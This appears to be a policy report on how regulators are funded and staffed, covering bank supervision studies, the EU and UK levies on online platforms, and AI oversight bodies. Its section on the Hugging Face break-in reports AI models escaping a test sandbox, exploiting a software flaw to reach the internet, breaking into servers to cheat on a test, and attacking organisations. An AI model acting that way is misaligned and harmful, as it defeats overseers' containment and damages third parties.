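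Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve shifted its attention to the biggest banks. After 2008, supervisory hours at banks with less than $10 billion in assets fell by more than 20%, adjusting for size and risk. Risk rose more at the small banks than it fell at the large ones. The shift may still have been right, since a large bank's failure does far more damage, but with enough staff it would have been unnecessary. The study estimates that if the Federal Reserve had had its 2014 staffing level in 2007, bank distress during the crisis and its immediate aftermath would have been about 10% lower. A budget tied to size alone would not have fully met the need for supervision, because a bank whose loans go bad needs more of it even if the bank has not grown.

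### The district that lost its supervisors

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly for housing. In September 1983, the bank for the ninth district, which covered Texas, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and New Mexico, moved from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice. Thirty-seven of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned instead of moving. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and together they covered almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

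*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018; later version in the *Review of Financial Studies*, 2021) used the move to measure what supervision does. The office moved because of airports and political influence in Congress, which had nothing to do with how the thrifts were doing. The rules also stayed the same, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare federally licensed thrifts in the ninth district with similar ones elsewhere that kept their supervisors.

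Examinations fell 28% in the ninth district and held steady nationally. The fall is smaller than the loss of supervisors because a separate federal staff did the examining, and fewer of them left. It also understates the loss of depth. Most of the later examinations were visits lasting part of a day, where several days had been normal. Over the next two years, the ninth district's thrifts diverged from the others in several ways:

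- Risky property lending and investment rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets on average, and by over seven points by the end of 1985.
- Assets grew 15% to 21% more than at other thrifts.
- Reported capital, the cushion against losses, rose slightly relative to assets, but only through accounting devices. Core capital fell by about one percentage point.

The extra risk led to roughly 24 more failures, which cost the government's insurance fund about $5.4 billion. Paying the 37 people who left even $100,000 a year each for two years would have cost $7.4 million. Failures in the district also cost more relative to the thrifts' size, because insolvent thrifts stayed open longer and had more bad assets.

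Two comparisons suggest that the oil boom and bust in Texas does not explain the rise in risky lending. Commercial banks in the same district faced the same economy under different supervisors, and they showed no comparable rise. The effect also appeared in a comparison of Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, two states with little oil.

The estimate of 24 failures is rougher than the estimates of lending because it combines the increase in risk with the rate at which similar risks led to failure in other districts. The case was also extreme, since supervision nearly stopped for two years and Congress had just allowed thrifts into kinds of lending unfamiliar to most of their managers. A regulator that loses 10% or 20% of its staff in a settled industry should not expect a proportionate share of these losses.

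Replacing the supervisors was slow because the district had to train new staff and a federal order to cut staff discouraged recruitment. In early 1986 the other eleven districts lent 250 people for six weeks. Examinations more than tripled from 1985, and staff sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The growth in risky lending then stopped.

### Washington Mutual and the agency it paid

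The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), created in 1989 after many thrifts had failed, had a different weakness, its reliance on fees from one institution. Like the OCC, it charged its institutions twice a year according to their size, condition and complexity. Its largest, Washington Mutual, had $300 billion in assets and paid at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008. That was 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a US Senate subcommittee report.

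Between 2004 and 2008, OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. They repeatedly criticised its lending, property appraisals and risk management, and the bank promised to fix the problems but did not. The Senate report found that the agency took no enforcement action to make the bank keep its promises until the bank was losing billions of dollars. Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history.

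The Senate investigators thought the fees had made the agency treat banks as constituents. American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs* reports that the OTS director, John Reich, called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent, asset-wise" in a May 2007 email. Senator Carl Levin, who led the investigation, said the agency was not supposed to work for the bank.

The email shows how the director saw the relationship but does not prove that the fees caused it. The agency also preferred to work with banks cooperatively, and many supervisors who did not depend on one large payer misjudged mortgage lending in those years. The FDIC's experience is more telling, because it had a strong reason to look closely at Washington Mutual, whose depositors it would have to pay if the bank failed. The OTS at times impeded the FDIC's examinations, and an agreement between the agencies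 restricted its access to information.

A regulator that gets 15% of its income from a single payer is heavily dependent on it by the standards of banking or data protection, where thousands of institutions share the cost. A levy on the small number of frontier AI developers would probably be more concentrated.

### Fees and the choice of supervisor

Washington Mutual could have left the OTS. An American bank's licence, or charter, determines its main supervisor, and a bank can apply to switch charters. A thrift that disliked the OTS could become a national bank under the OCC or take a state charter, and would then pay its fees to its new supervisor.

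Dependence on fees can cause trouble even when companies have no such choice. Washington Mutual provided 12% to 15% of the OTS's revenue, all of which the agency lost when the bank failed. Making the bank shrink by a third would have cut the agency's revenue by roughly 4% to 5%. An agency whose fees rise with each bank's size has a financial interest in keeping its biggest banks big and open.

A bank that can choose its supervisor can also threaten to leave over any particular decision. The threat works even if taxpayers fund the agency, because an agency that loses its banks loses its purpose and its staff. A pro rata assessment deals with the dependence on fees, since the remaining companies make up the difference when one shrinks or leaves. Removing the choice of supervisor takes a law that assigns each company to one regulator. For example, a drug company that wants to sell in the United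 States has to go to the FDA, even if it pays large fees and dislikes the reviewers.

The OCC still competes for banks. It says it wants to attract new entrants, which gives it a reason to keep its fees low and could give it a reason to keep its inspections light. Some competition may be useful if it makes agencies quicker and less wasteful, but a bank deciding where to apply is a poor judge of whether a supervisor is strict enough.

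In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues compared state and federal supervisors, who take turns examining many state-licensed banks on a fixed legal schedule. Both therefore examine the same bank under the same rules, and neither the bank's riskiness nor its preferences determine which supervisor comes next.

Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. The same banks reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal supervision, which suggests that federal examiners made them admit losses sooner. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, according to the 2012 version of *Inconsistent Regulators*.

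Fees alone do not explain the gap. *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, a summary of the research, attributes it to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. State supervisors may be reluctant to force a local bank to cut its lending, or may lack the people to find the problems. The research found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks.

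There is less evidence on the effect of the fees alone. The working paper *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) studied how fee structure affects supervisors' incentives. Kandrac and Schlusche cite a later version for the finding that banks under lenient supervision put off correcting their problems until the extra risk harms them. At Washington Mutual that took several years, during which the OTS collected its fees in full. A regulator that is lenient with its main payers may therefore look successful for a long time.

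### Examiners who work inside the bank

The OCC and the Federal Reserve keep teams of examiners at the largest US banks all year. These resident examiners have offices or regular access at the bank, read its internal reports and question its managers as decisions are being made. Examiners visit smaller banks instead of staying there. In the Federal Reserve's records, companies with more than $10 billion in assets averaged about four examinations a year, and smaller ones averaged less than one.

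The argument for placing supervisors inside banks is that they learn things there that never appear in financial statements, such as which managers other staff listen to or how a bank handles bad news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017) describes a study of banks whose supervisors closed a nearby field office. The banks took more risk afterwards, especially where the closure lengthened the drive between bank and supervisor.

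Big banks also seem to respond to extra supervision. Each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts supervises its largest few banks more closely than banks of similar size that rank lower in their own districts. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the top-ranked banks get about 86% more hours of supervision. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared the two groups and found that the closely supervised banks had less risky loan portfolios, without growing more slowly or earning less.

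But examiners who spend years in one bank may come to accept its managers' view of its risks, or may hope to work there. After senior examiners leave their agency, US law bars them for a year from taking a job at a bank they were responsible for shortly before. Agencies also rotate the people who lead teams at large banks. Both rules limit the danger, but agencies lose some knowledge because each new leader has to get to know the bank.

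The outsiders who went to the ninth district in 1986 are the best evidence that supervisors can do their job without already knowing the firms they examine. They knew nothing about the individual thrifts, and the growth in risky lending still stopped when they arrived. But they were looking for crude problems at thrifts that nobody had examined properly for two or three years. At a large bank with complicated trading or lending, a visitor might need most of six weeks to find out where to look.

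None of these studies compares a resident team with a visiting team of the same size at the same kind of bank. Working near a bank or spending many hours there is not the same as being resident, so the research supports closeness and time at a large bank more firmly than it supports a permanent desk there. A regulator could get much of the benefit from frequent visits and direct access to the bank's systems, and occasionally send in outsiders to check the resident team's conclusions.

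Examiners also need someone to act on what they find. Until the mid-1980s, thrift examiners could look for rule violations but could not ask for corrections. Supervisors had that power, but the two groups communicated poorly. At Washington Mutual, more inspection hours would probably have added to the list of 500 deficiencies without changing the outcome, because the agency's leaders were unwilling to enforce the findings they already had.

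## Levies on large online platforms in the EU and the UK

A bank's assets are a workable base for a supervision fee because even a struggling bank has assets. Choosing a base is harder for online platforms, since a platform can have 100 million users and make no profit. The EU and the UK both make platforms pay for their own supervision. The EU divides the cost according to users and caps each platform's fee based on its profit, while the UK divides the cost according to revenue.

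### How the EU fee works

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law of 2022, requires online services to deal with illegal content. The largest must also assess and reduce the wider risks they create. National authorities supervise most services, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, takes charge of those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law calls them very large online platforms and very large online search engines. The Commission charges their providers a yearly fee, which it calculates in four steps under rules that the European Commission adopted in 2023:

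1. It estimates what supervision will cost next year, including staff, software and outside experts.
2. It divides the cost among the designated services in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU.
3. It caps each provider's total at 0.05% of its worldwide net income (profit after all expenses and taxes) in the previous financial year.
4. It shares out whatever the caps have removed among providers still below their own caps. The EU budget pays anything left over.

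Suppose supervision costs €50 million and three companies run one designated service each.

| Company | EU users | Net income | Share by users | Cap | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | €80 billion | €20m | €40m | €38m |
| B | 50 million | €24 billion | €10m | €12m | €12m |
| C | 100 million | a loss | €20m | €0 | €0 |

C has as many users as A but pays nothing. A and B cover its €20 million share, and because B soon reaches its cap, A pays almost twice its own share by users. If A's profit were €60 billion, its cap would be €30 million and the missing €8 million would have to come from the EU budget.

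### What the Commission has charged

The Commission charged about €45 million in 2023 for its supervision in 2024. In 2024 it charged €58.2 million for 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and in 2025 it charged €54.8 million for 2026 (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026).

The Commission's 2026 report gives the total but not each company's fee. Google probably pays the most, because it has five designated services and very large profits. Meta put its fee for 2024 at €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). The cap of 0.05% of net income probably determined that fee, since Meta's accounts show a net income of $23.2 billion for 2022, and 0.05% of that is $11.6 million, or about €11 million.

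Amazon, Snap and Pinterest all had designated services in 2023 but should have paid nothing in the first round, because all three reported net losses for 2022. Amazon's loss of $2.7 billion was largely due to a fall in the value of its shares in the electric vehicle maker Rivian. Its sales rose 9% in 2022, and the fall in Rivian's shares did not reduce the cost of supervising its online shop. In 2023 Amazon made a profit of $30.4 billion, which raised its cap from zero to about $15 million. Snap and Pinterest lost money again, so they should have paid nothing in the second round either.

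Meta complained to Insurance Journal (2025) that companies with losses leave others to pay "a larger and disproportionate amount of the total". The arithmetic supports this complaint, but the cap on Meta's own levy limits how much of the others' share it has to pay. If Meta was already at the cap in the first round, Google and other profitable providers covered any further shortfall.

### Money the Commission could not spend

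In 2025 the Commission spent €42.6 million on fee-funded work, 27% less than the €58.2 million it had charged. About half of the surplus arose because it hired staff later than planned. It recruited 80 people for DSA work during the year, but fee-funded tasks took the time of only about 138 full-time staff. For each of the 24 services designated at the end of 2025, the Commission used the equivalent of fewer than six full-time staff and spent about €1.8 million. The 270 staff that Ireland's data protection commission cited when it asked for more money presumably included people who joined late or also did other work.

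Two-thirds of the 138 were contract agents, who cost the Commission about half as much as officials. The Commission also paid €5 million to the EU's intellectual property office for expertise on intellectual property risks. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, the Commission's own group of specialists in how platforms' algorithms work, received €1 million for supporting investigations.

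Companies get the surplus back slowly. The Commission will take the €15.7 million left from 2025 into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. The delay is harmless when the regulator has overcharged, but would matter more if a new kind of service or a crisis pushed costs above the estimate.

Like the FDA's user fees, the EU fee can pay only for listed tasks. It covers designating and supervising the largest services, running shared databases and supporting the board of national authorities. In 2025 the EU budget paid for another €3.6 million of DSA work, including general policy guidance and support for enforcement against smaller platforms.

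### The judgments of September 2025

Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills. On 10 September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the Commission's decisions on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission had used the wrong legal form.

The Commission can supplement an EU law with general rules through a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. It applies existing rules to particular companies through implementing decisions. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court ruled that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a delegated act rather than only in implementing decisions. The court considered the method an essential part of the fee because user numbers determine each company's share, but it did not fault the duty to pay.

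The court also kept the effects of the annulled decisions in place temporarily, so the Commission did not have to refund the money at once (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). It gave the Commission up to 12 months from the day the judgments become final to replace the decisions. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the Commission can do this with a new delegated act or by adding the counting method to its 2023 fee regulation. Newman's *Platforms to see EU Digital Services Act 'supervisory' fee rule change* (2025) reported in May, before the Commission lost, that it was planning to change the rule.

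Both cases then went to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and the Commission still listed them as under appeal in March 2026. A judgment is not final until any appeal ends, so the appeals delay the 12-month deadline. The Commission kept charging fees in the meantime, and every provider paid its 2025 fee on time.

Companies have paid the levy and still sued over it. By March 2026 the Commission faced two cases over its 2023 fee decisions, three over those of 2024 and six over those of 2025. Amazon, the fashion retailer Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had joined Meta, TikTok and Google in suing. Legislators could have avoided some of this litigation by writing the method for counting users into the DSA itself, because the Commission could not then have put it in the wrong kind of act.

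### ChatGPT and the fee

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, bringing the number of designated services to 28, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the DSA's top tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra rules. The fee applies to every provider of a designated service, so OpenAI is now subject to it. No such fee funds the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI.

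OpenAI will probably owe no levy at first. PPC Land (2026) reports that it declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, which would give it a substantial share of the levy based on users. But the levy is capped at zero for a provider that makes a loss, however many users it has. The cap for a bill sent in late 2026 would depend on 2025 results, and OpenAI was losing billions of dollars that year. Profitable providers, including Google, would then pay for supervising ChatGPT, which competes with Google's Gemini chatbot.

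A provider needs a net income of about €3.5 billion to owe €1.8 million, the average cost per service in 2025. Roblox, the games platform that the Commission designated on the same day, has also reported a loss every year since it went public in 2021.

Supervising ChatGPT could easily take more work than supervising the average service, because the Commission has never applied the Digital Services Act (DSA) to a chatbot. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect that many of the questions the designation raises will be answered only through supervision. The Commission may receive no additional income from OpenAI for this work.

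### The UK's levy on revenue

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services to protect users, especially children, from illegal and harmful content. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Act and recovers the cost through fees on companies that run these services. A company's fee depends on its qualifying worldwide revenue, which is what it earns globally from the parts of its services where people can come across other users' posts, search results or pornography.

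Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) sets out the calculation:

rate = Ofcom's online safety costs ÷ total qualifying revenue of all the companies that pay

Companies pay Ofcom's levy if their qualifying revenue is at least £250 million, unless they earn less than £10 million from UK users. The first charging year is 2026/27, and Ofcom bases the bills on 2024 revenue. Ofcom indicated a rate of 0.02% to 0.03%, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), so a company with £1 billion of qualifying revenue would pay £200,000 to £300,000. Ofcom set the exact rate and sent the first invoices in October 2026.

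Ofcom budgeted £72.6 million for online safety in 2025/26, the last year before the levy, up from £41.6 million three years earlier. If the first levy year costs about the same, the indicated rate implies that the companies paying have between £240 billion and £360 billion of qualifying revenue in total.

Just over 40 providers notified Ofcom for the first year, while the Act covers more than 100,000 services, according to SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* (2026). A few dozen large companies therefore pay for the supervision of a huge number of small ones. The UK's data protection regulator instead collects mostly small fees from more than a million organisations.

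The levy took three years to arrive after the Act became law in October 2023, because Ofcom first had to wait for regulations defining revenue and setting the threshold, consult on its charging principles and check the companies' figures. In the meantime, it paid for the work with the share of radio spectrum licence fees that the law lets it keep. A new regulator without similar income would need public money to get started.

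Ofcom must also keep its total spending within a cap agreed with the government, so when the companies' revenue grows, the levy rate falls and the budget stays the same, as with the SEC's fee on share sales. But the levy makes it easier for ministers to approve a larger budget, since taxpayers do not pay for it.

### Meta's case against Ofcom

Meta has asked the High Court to review how Ofcom calculates its fees and fines. Meta argues that they should be based on UK revenue instead of worldwide revenue (The Next Web, *Meta takes Ofcom to the High Court*). Ofcom says it "struck a careful balance" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta challenges Ofcom’s online safety fine maths in UK court*).

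Charging fees on worldwide rather than UK revenue changes some bills considerably. At a rate of 0.025%, a company with £250 million of qualifying revenue pays £62,500. That is 0.025% of its UK revenue if it earns everything in the UK, but over 0.6% if it earns only £10 million there. The government told the House of Lords that Ofcom believes using worldwide revenue reflects the global nature of online services and treats providers fairly, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary debates.

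Fines probably matter more to Meta than fees. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, so a ruling that only UK revenue counts would lower Meta's maximum fine by far more than it would lower its fees. A ruling against Ofcom on fees alone need not reduce its income, because it could charge a higher rate on the smaller revenue base.

The High Court granted permission for the case in March 2026 and heard it in October, after moving the hearing forward from November. Meta was still waiting for the judgment at the start of November, according to InternetUA's *Компанії Meta, TikTok та X програли суд проти британського регулятора* (2026), which cites Reuters.

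Meta, TikTok and X lost a separate case against Ofcom on 30 October. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reports that Ofcom had demanded detailed figures on their content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content. X said that complying would cost it millions of pounds. This ruling may matter more than the fee case for how deeply Ofcom can inspect platforms, because a larger budget would not have let Ofcom obtain those figures.

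### Users, profit or revenue

| Base | Does it grow with the regulator's workload? | Can accounting change it? | Does it hold up in a bad year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Roughly, but it misses complexity | Hardly, though the counting method matters | Usually |
| Net income | Poorly | Yes, and for reasons unrelated to the service | No, it can fall below zero |
| Worldwide revenue | Partly, but it misses free services | Less, though companies must decide which revenue counts | Usually |

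Of the three measures, user numbers come closest to showing how many people a service could harm, which is what platform supervisors worry about. They are a weaker guide to how much work it takes to check the service. In 2025 the Commission opened formal proceedings against four pornography platforms over the protection of children, an issue that depends on who the users are as well as how many there are. A monthly count of chatbot users also treats someone who asks one question the same as someone who uses the chatbot all day, and it may miss people who use the same model through another company's software.

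Net income is the easiest measure to change through accounting, but companies have little reason to manipulate it for the sake of the EU fee, because reducing reported profit by €1 billion would save a company at most €500,000. But profit also changes for other reasons, such as heavy research spending or a fall in the value of an investment. In 2022, Meta's revenue fell by 1% and its net income by 41%, which cut its fee cap by 41% too, although Facebook and Instagram were no easier to supervise.

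Revenue is steadier, and companies already report it under accounting standards, but it is difficult to decide which revenue belongs to the regulated service. Under the UK rules, a company that sells adverts across a search engine, a video site and an email service has to split the income on a "just and reasonable" basis. Ofcom had to send formal information requests to some of the first companies that notified it. It then reminded providers to explain how they had divided their revenue and not to subtract costs they normally report separately.

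Basing a levy on worldwide revenue avoids a common dispute over which country a sale took place in. The levy on UK revenue that Meta prefers would better match the UK's share of a company's business, but it would bring that dispute back and give companies a reason to book sales elsewhere.

If every company's revenue fell by a fifth, Ofcom would raise its rate and collect the same amount, because it divides a fixed cost among the companies. The Commission can do this only until providers reach their fee caps, so to collect the €54.8 million it charged in 2025, it needs providers with a combined net income of at least €110 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in 2024, so the EU fee is secure while a few very profitable companies remain in the scheme. In an industry where most large companies made losses, taxpayers would pay almost the whole bill.

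The EU could fix this by basing the cap on revenue instead of profit, while still dividing the cost among platforms by their number of users. The cap would continue to protect small companies, but a large company could no longer escape the fee because it had spent heavily on growth. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, would still pay little because its revenue is modest, even though it has many users.

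## AI oversight bodies on fixed budgets

The European Commission can charge large online platforms for supervising them, but taxpayers fund its supervision of AI developers. Taxpayers also fund the bodies that test advanced AI in the UK, the United States and Australia, while New York State has chosen to fund its office with fees from developers. None of the four government-funded bodies has a budget that rises automatically as the industry grows, and only the EU body can force a company to do anything.

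### The powers of the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that applies the AI Act. National authorities enforce the Act's rules on most AI systems. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act sets stricter rules for models that pose what it calls systemic risk, for example by helping with large cyberattacks or escaping human control.

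Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but for the first year the Office could only ask for their cooperation. On 2 August 2026 it gained three powers, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out in order of severity:

1. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information, such as test reports and summaries of training data.
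2. If the documents are not enough, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must give access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because one body handles every case, a single national authority cannot delay enforcement, as Ireland's could under the GDPR. But if the AI Office is short of staff, national authorities cannot take over its cases.

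A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act also expanded the AI Office's remit to cover AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, which include most of the best-known chatbots, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities were poorly placed to take on more work. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, only eight of the 27 member states appeared on the Commission's list (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

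### Counting the Office's staff

Reports of the Office's size differ because they count different groups at different times.

| Date | Whole Office | AI safety unit | Safety and compliance units together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | | |
| 2026, before August | more than 140 | over 40 | |
| Late July 2026 | | 36 | 71 |
| 2027, if it fills every planned post | | | about 111 |

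The safety unit checks how the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports the figure of "over 40", which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave in reply to a member of the European Parliament. The lower figure comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit may have lost people since Virkkunen's reply, or she may have counted some who were only attached to it. The later figure better reflects the Office's staffing when its powers began, and it leaves 35 people for the compliance unit.

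In July 2026 the Commission advertised roughly 40 new jobs for the two units, which would raise their combined staff by more than half. The posts are for 2027 and depend on the EU's budget for that year and its spending framework for 2028 to 2034. The Commission also reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment (European Commission, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). Some of the posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so fewer than 40 will go to technical specialists.

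The Office has missed a staffing target before. In autumn 2025 it planned to hire 35 more people by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought its staff to about 160, but some months later Virkkunen put the number at a little over 140. In November 2025 it also planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a scheme in which companies test AI under supervision, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

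Transformer puts the Office's budget at €46.5 million, citing the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. It compares this with the UK institute's initial £100 million, so neither sum is necessarily a yearly budget. For scale, the Commission charged platforms €54.8 million for one year of supervision under the Digital Services Act.

The EU AI Office is funded from the EU budget, and the Commission decides how much of its staff and money the Office gets. European data protection authorities at least have a legal right to a separate public budget. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) considered a separate EU agency for AI, which would give the Commission less day-to-day control. They preferred to keep some work inside the Commission and give some to agencies at arm's length.

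### Pay and hiring rules

The Office advertised salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000 in 2025, and EU staff pay little tax on them. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that this would be good pay in most sectors but cannot compete with what AI specialists earn elsewhere. Technical staff at the leading developers can earn more than $1 million a year.

A larger budget would not remove the other obstacles to hiring. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applicants must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to hire from all 27 member states. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small and that many of these people have moved to the United States or to cities other than Brussels.

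Candidates for the 2027 posts also need a second EU language and have to pass an EU selection test. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years at most. The Irish Data Protection Commission's inquiry into Google's use of location data took six years, so an investigator who joined the AI Office at the start of a case like that could have to leave as it ended.

Senior posts have taken a long time to fill too. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has since taken the job. The Advisory Forum, which brings in companies, researchers and civil society, was also late. Applications closed in September 2025. Campaign groups wrote to complain about the delay, and Statewatch published their letter as *Joint letter to challenge the delay and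 limited transparency*. The Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026.

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts. The panel gives the AI Office technical skill that it might never attract at its pay scales. But the members serve for two years and have other jobs, so they can judge evidence or help with an evaluation more easily than they can supervise a company continuously.

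### The first requests and the Hugging Face break-in

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from a Spanish trade blog, gives the number as more than thirty.

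Written requests are a sensible start for a small team because they let it reach the whole industry at once, but they are also the shallowest kind of inspection. Like the SEC's examinations by correspondence, they show what a company says about its models, and staff still have to read several dozen sets of answers and decide which to test.

The Office already had a serious incident to deal with. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stan reports that they did so to cheat on the test. Anthropic later disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

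Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. The EU AI Office could not compel anyone to answer questions until August, so at first it relied on what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office judged those documents insufficient and sent both companies specific requests for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

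By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. It could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Five months may look slow for an incident this serious, but a lack of staff is only one possible reason. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers doubt whether the Act covers the incidents. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but it would have to make that case carefully because the companies could challenge it in court. More engineers would help the Commission establish what the models did, but would help much less in settling what the law covers.

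The pace is also similar to that of the Commission's first cases under the Digital Services Act. The rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph points out that the platform team was larger and drew on years of experience in competition cases, which the AI Office lacks.

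### The proposal for 160 staff

Pour Demain, a think tank, found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement it faces. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph, and an open letter in 2026 called for the same number. The Office's own target in 2025 was also 160, but that covered all its staff, including those who promote AI or work on other rules. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people.

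The Commission's platform team is a useful check on these numbers because it is in the same department and also supervises a few dozen services run by very large companies. It already used the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff in 2025. A target of 160 for AI is therefore modest by the Commission's own standards, since there is little reason to think AI models are much easier to supervise than social networks.

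Reaching 160 people by the end of 2030 looks feasible in theory. If the Office fills all the posts planned for 2027 and nobody leaves, its two units will have about 111 people and would then need to grow by about 13% a year. The comparison is rough, because the compliance unit also works on rules unrelated to general-purpose models.

Staff growth of 13% a year may not be enough to maintain the depth of inspection. In bank supervision, hours needed to grow about 0.6% for every 1% that a bank grew. If the same ratio held for AI, staff growth of 13% would keep up with developers growing by about 23% a year. The leading developers' revenue has grown many times faster than that, though revenue overstates the growth in the work of overseeing them. A staff target for 2030 also has the same weakness as a fixed appropriation, because it stays at 160 until somebody persuades the Commission to change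 it, even if the industry grows faster than Pour Demain expected.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, launched in 2023, studies what advanced models can do and how they might cause harm. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. It was then about twice the size of the EU AI Office, even though the UK has no law like the AI Act for it to enforce.

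The UK AI Security Institute does not face several of the EU's hiring obstacles. It can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it could act like a start-up within government. Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. At least two people left the EU AI Office for the institute in 2025, so the two bodies were competing for some of the same specialists.

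Its annual budget appears to be about US$80 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of that amount. An Australian senator's figure of $120 million is consistent with this, since he was presumably using Australian dollars.

The institute depends on developers' consent, because it cannot demand access to a model or order a developer to delay a release. Developers have reasons to cooperate, including free testing by experts and a better reputation, but those reasons are weakest when a developer expects a bad result. The institute's staff may therefore be skilled enough to find a serious problem in a model but lack the authority to make the developer fix it.

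### The US centre

The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Developers share their models with it voluntarily.

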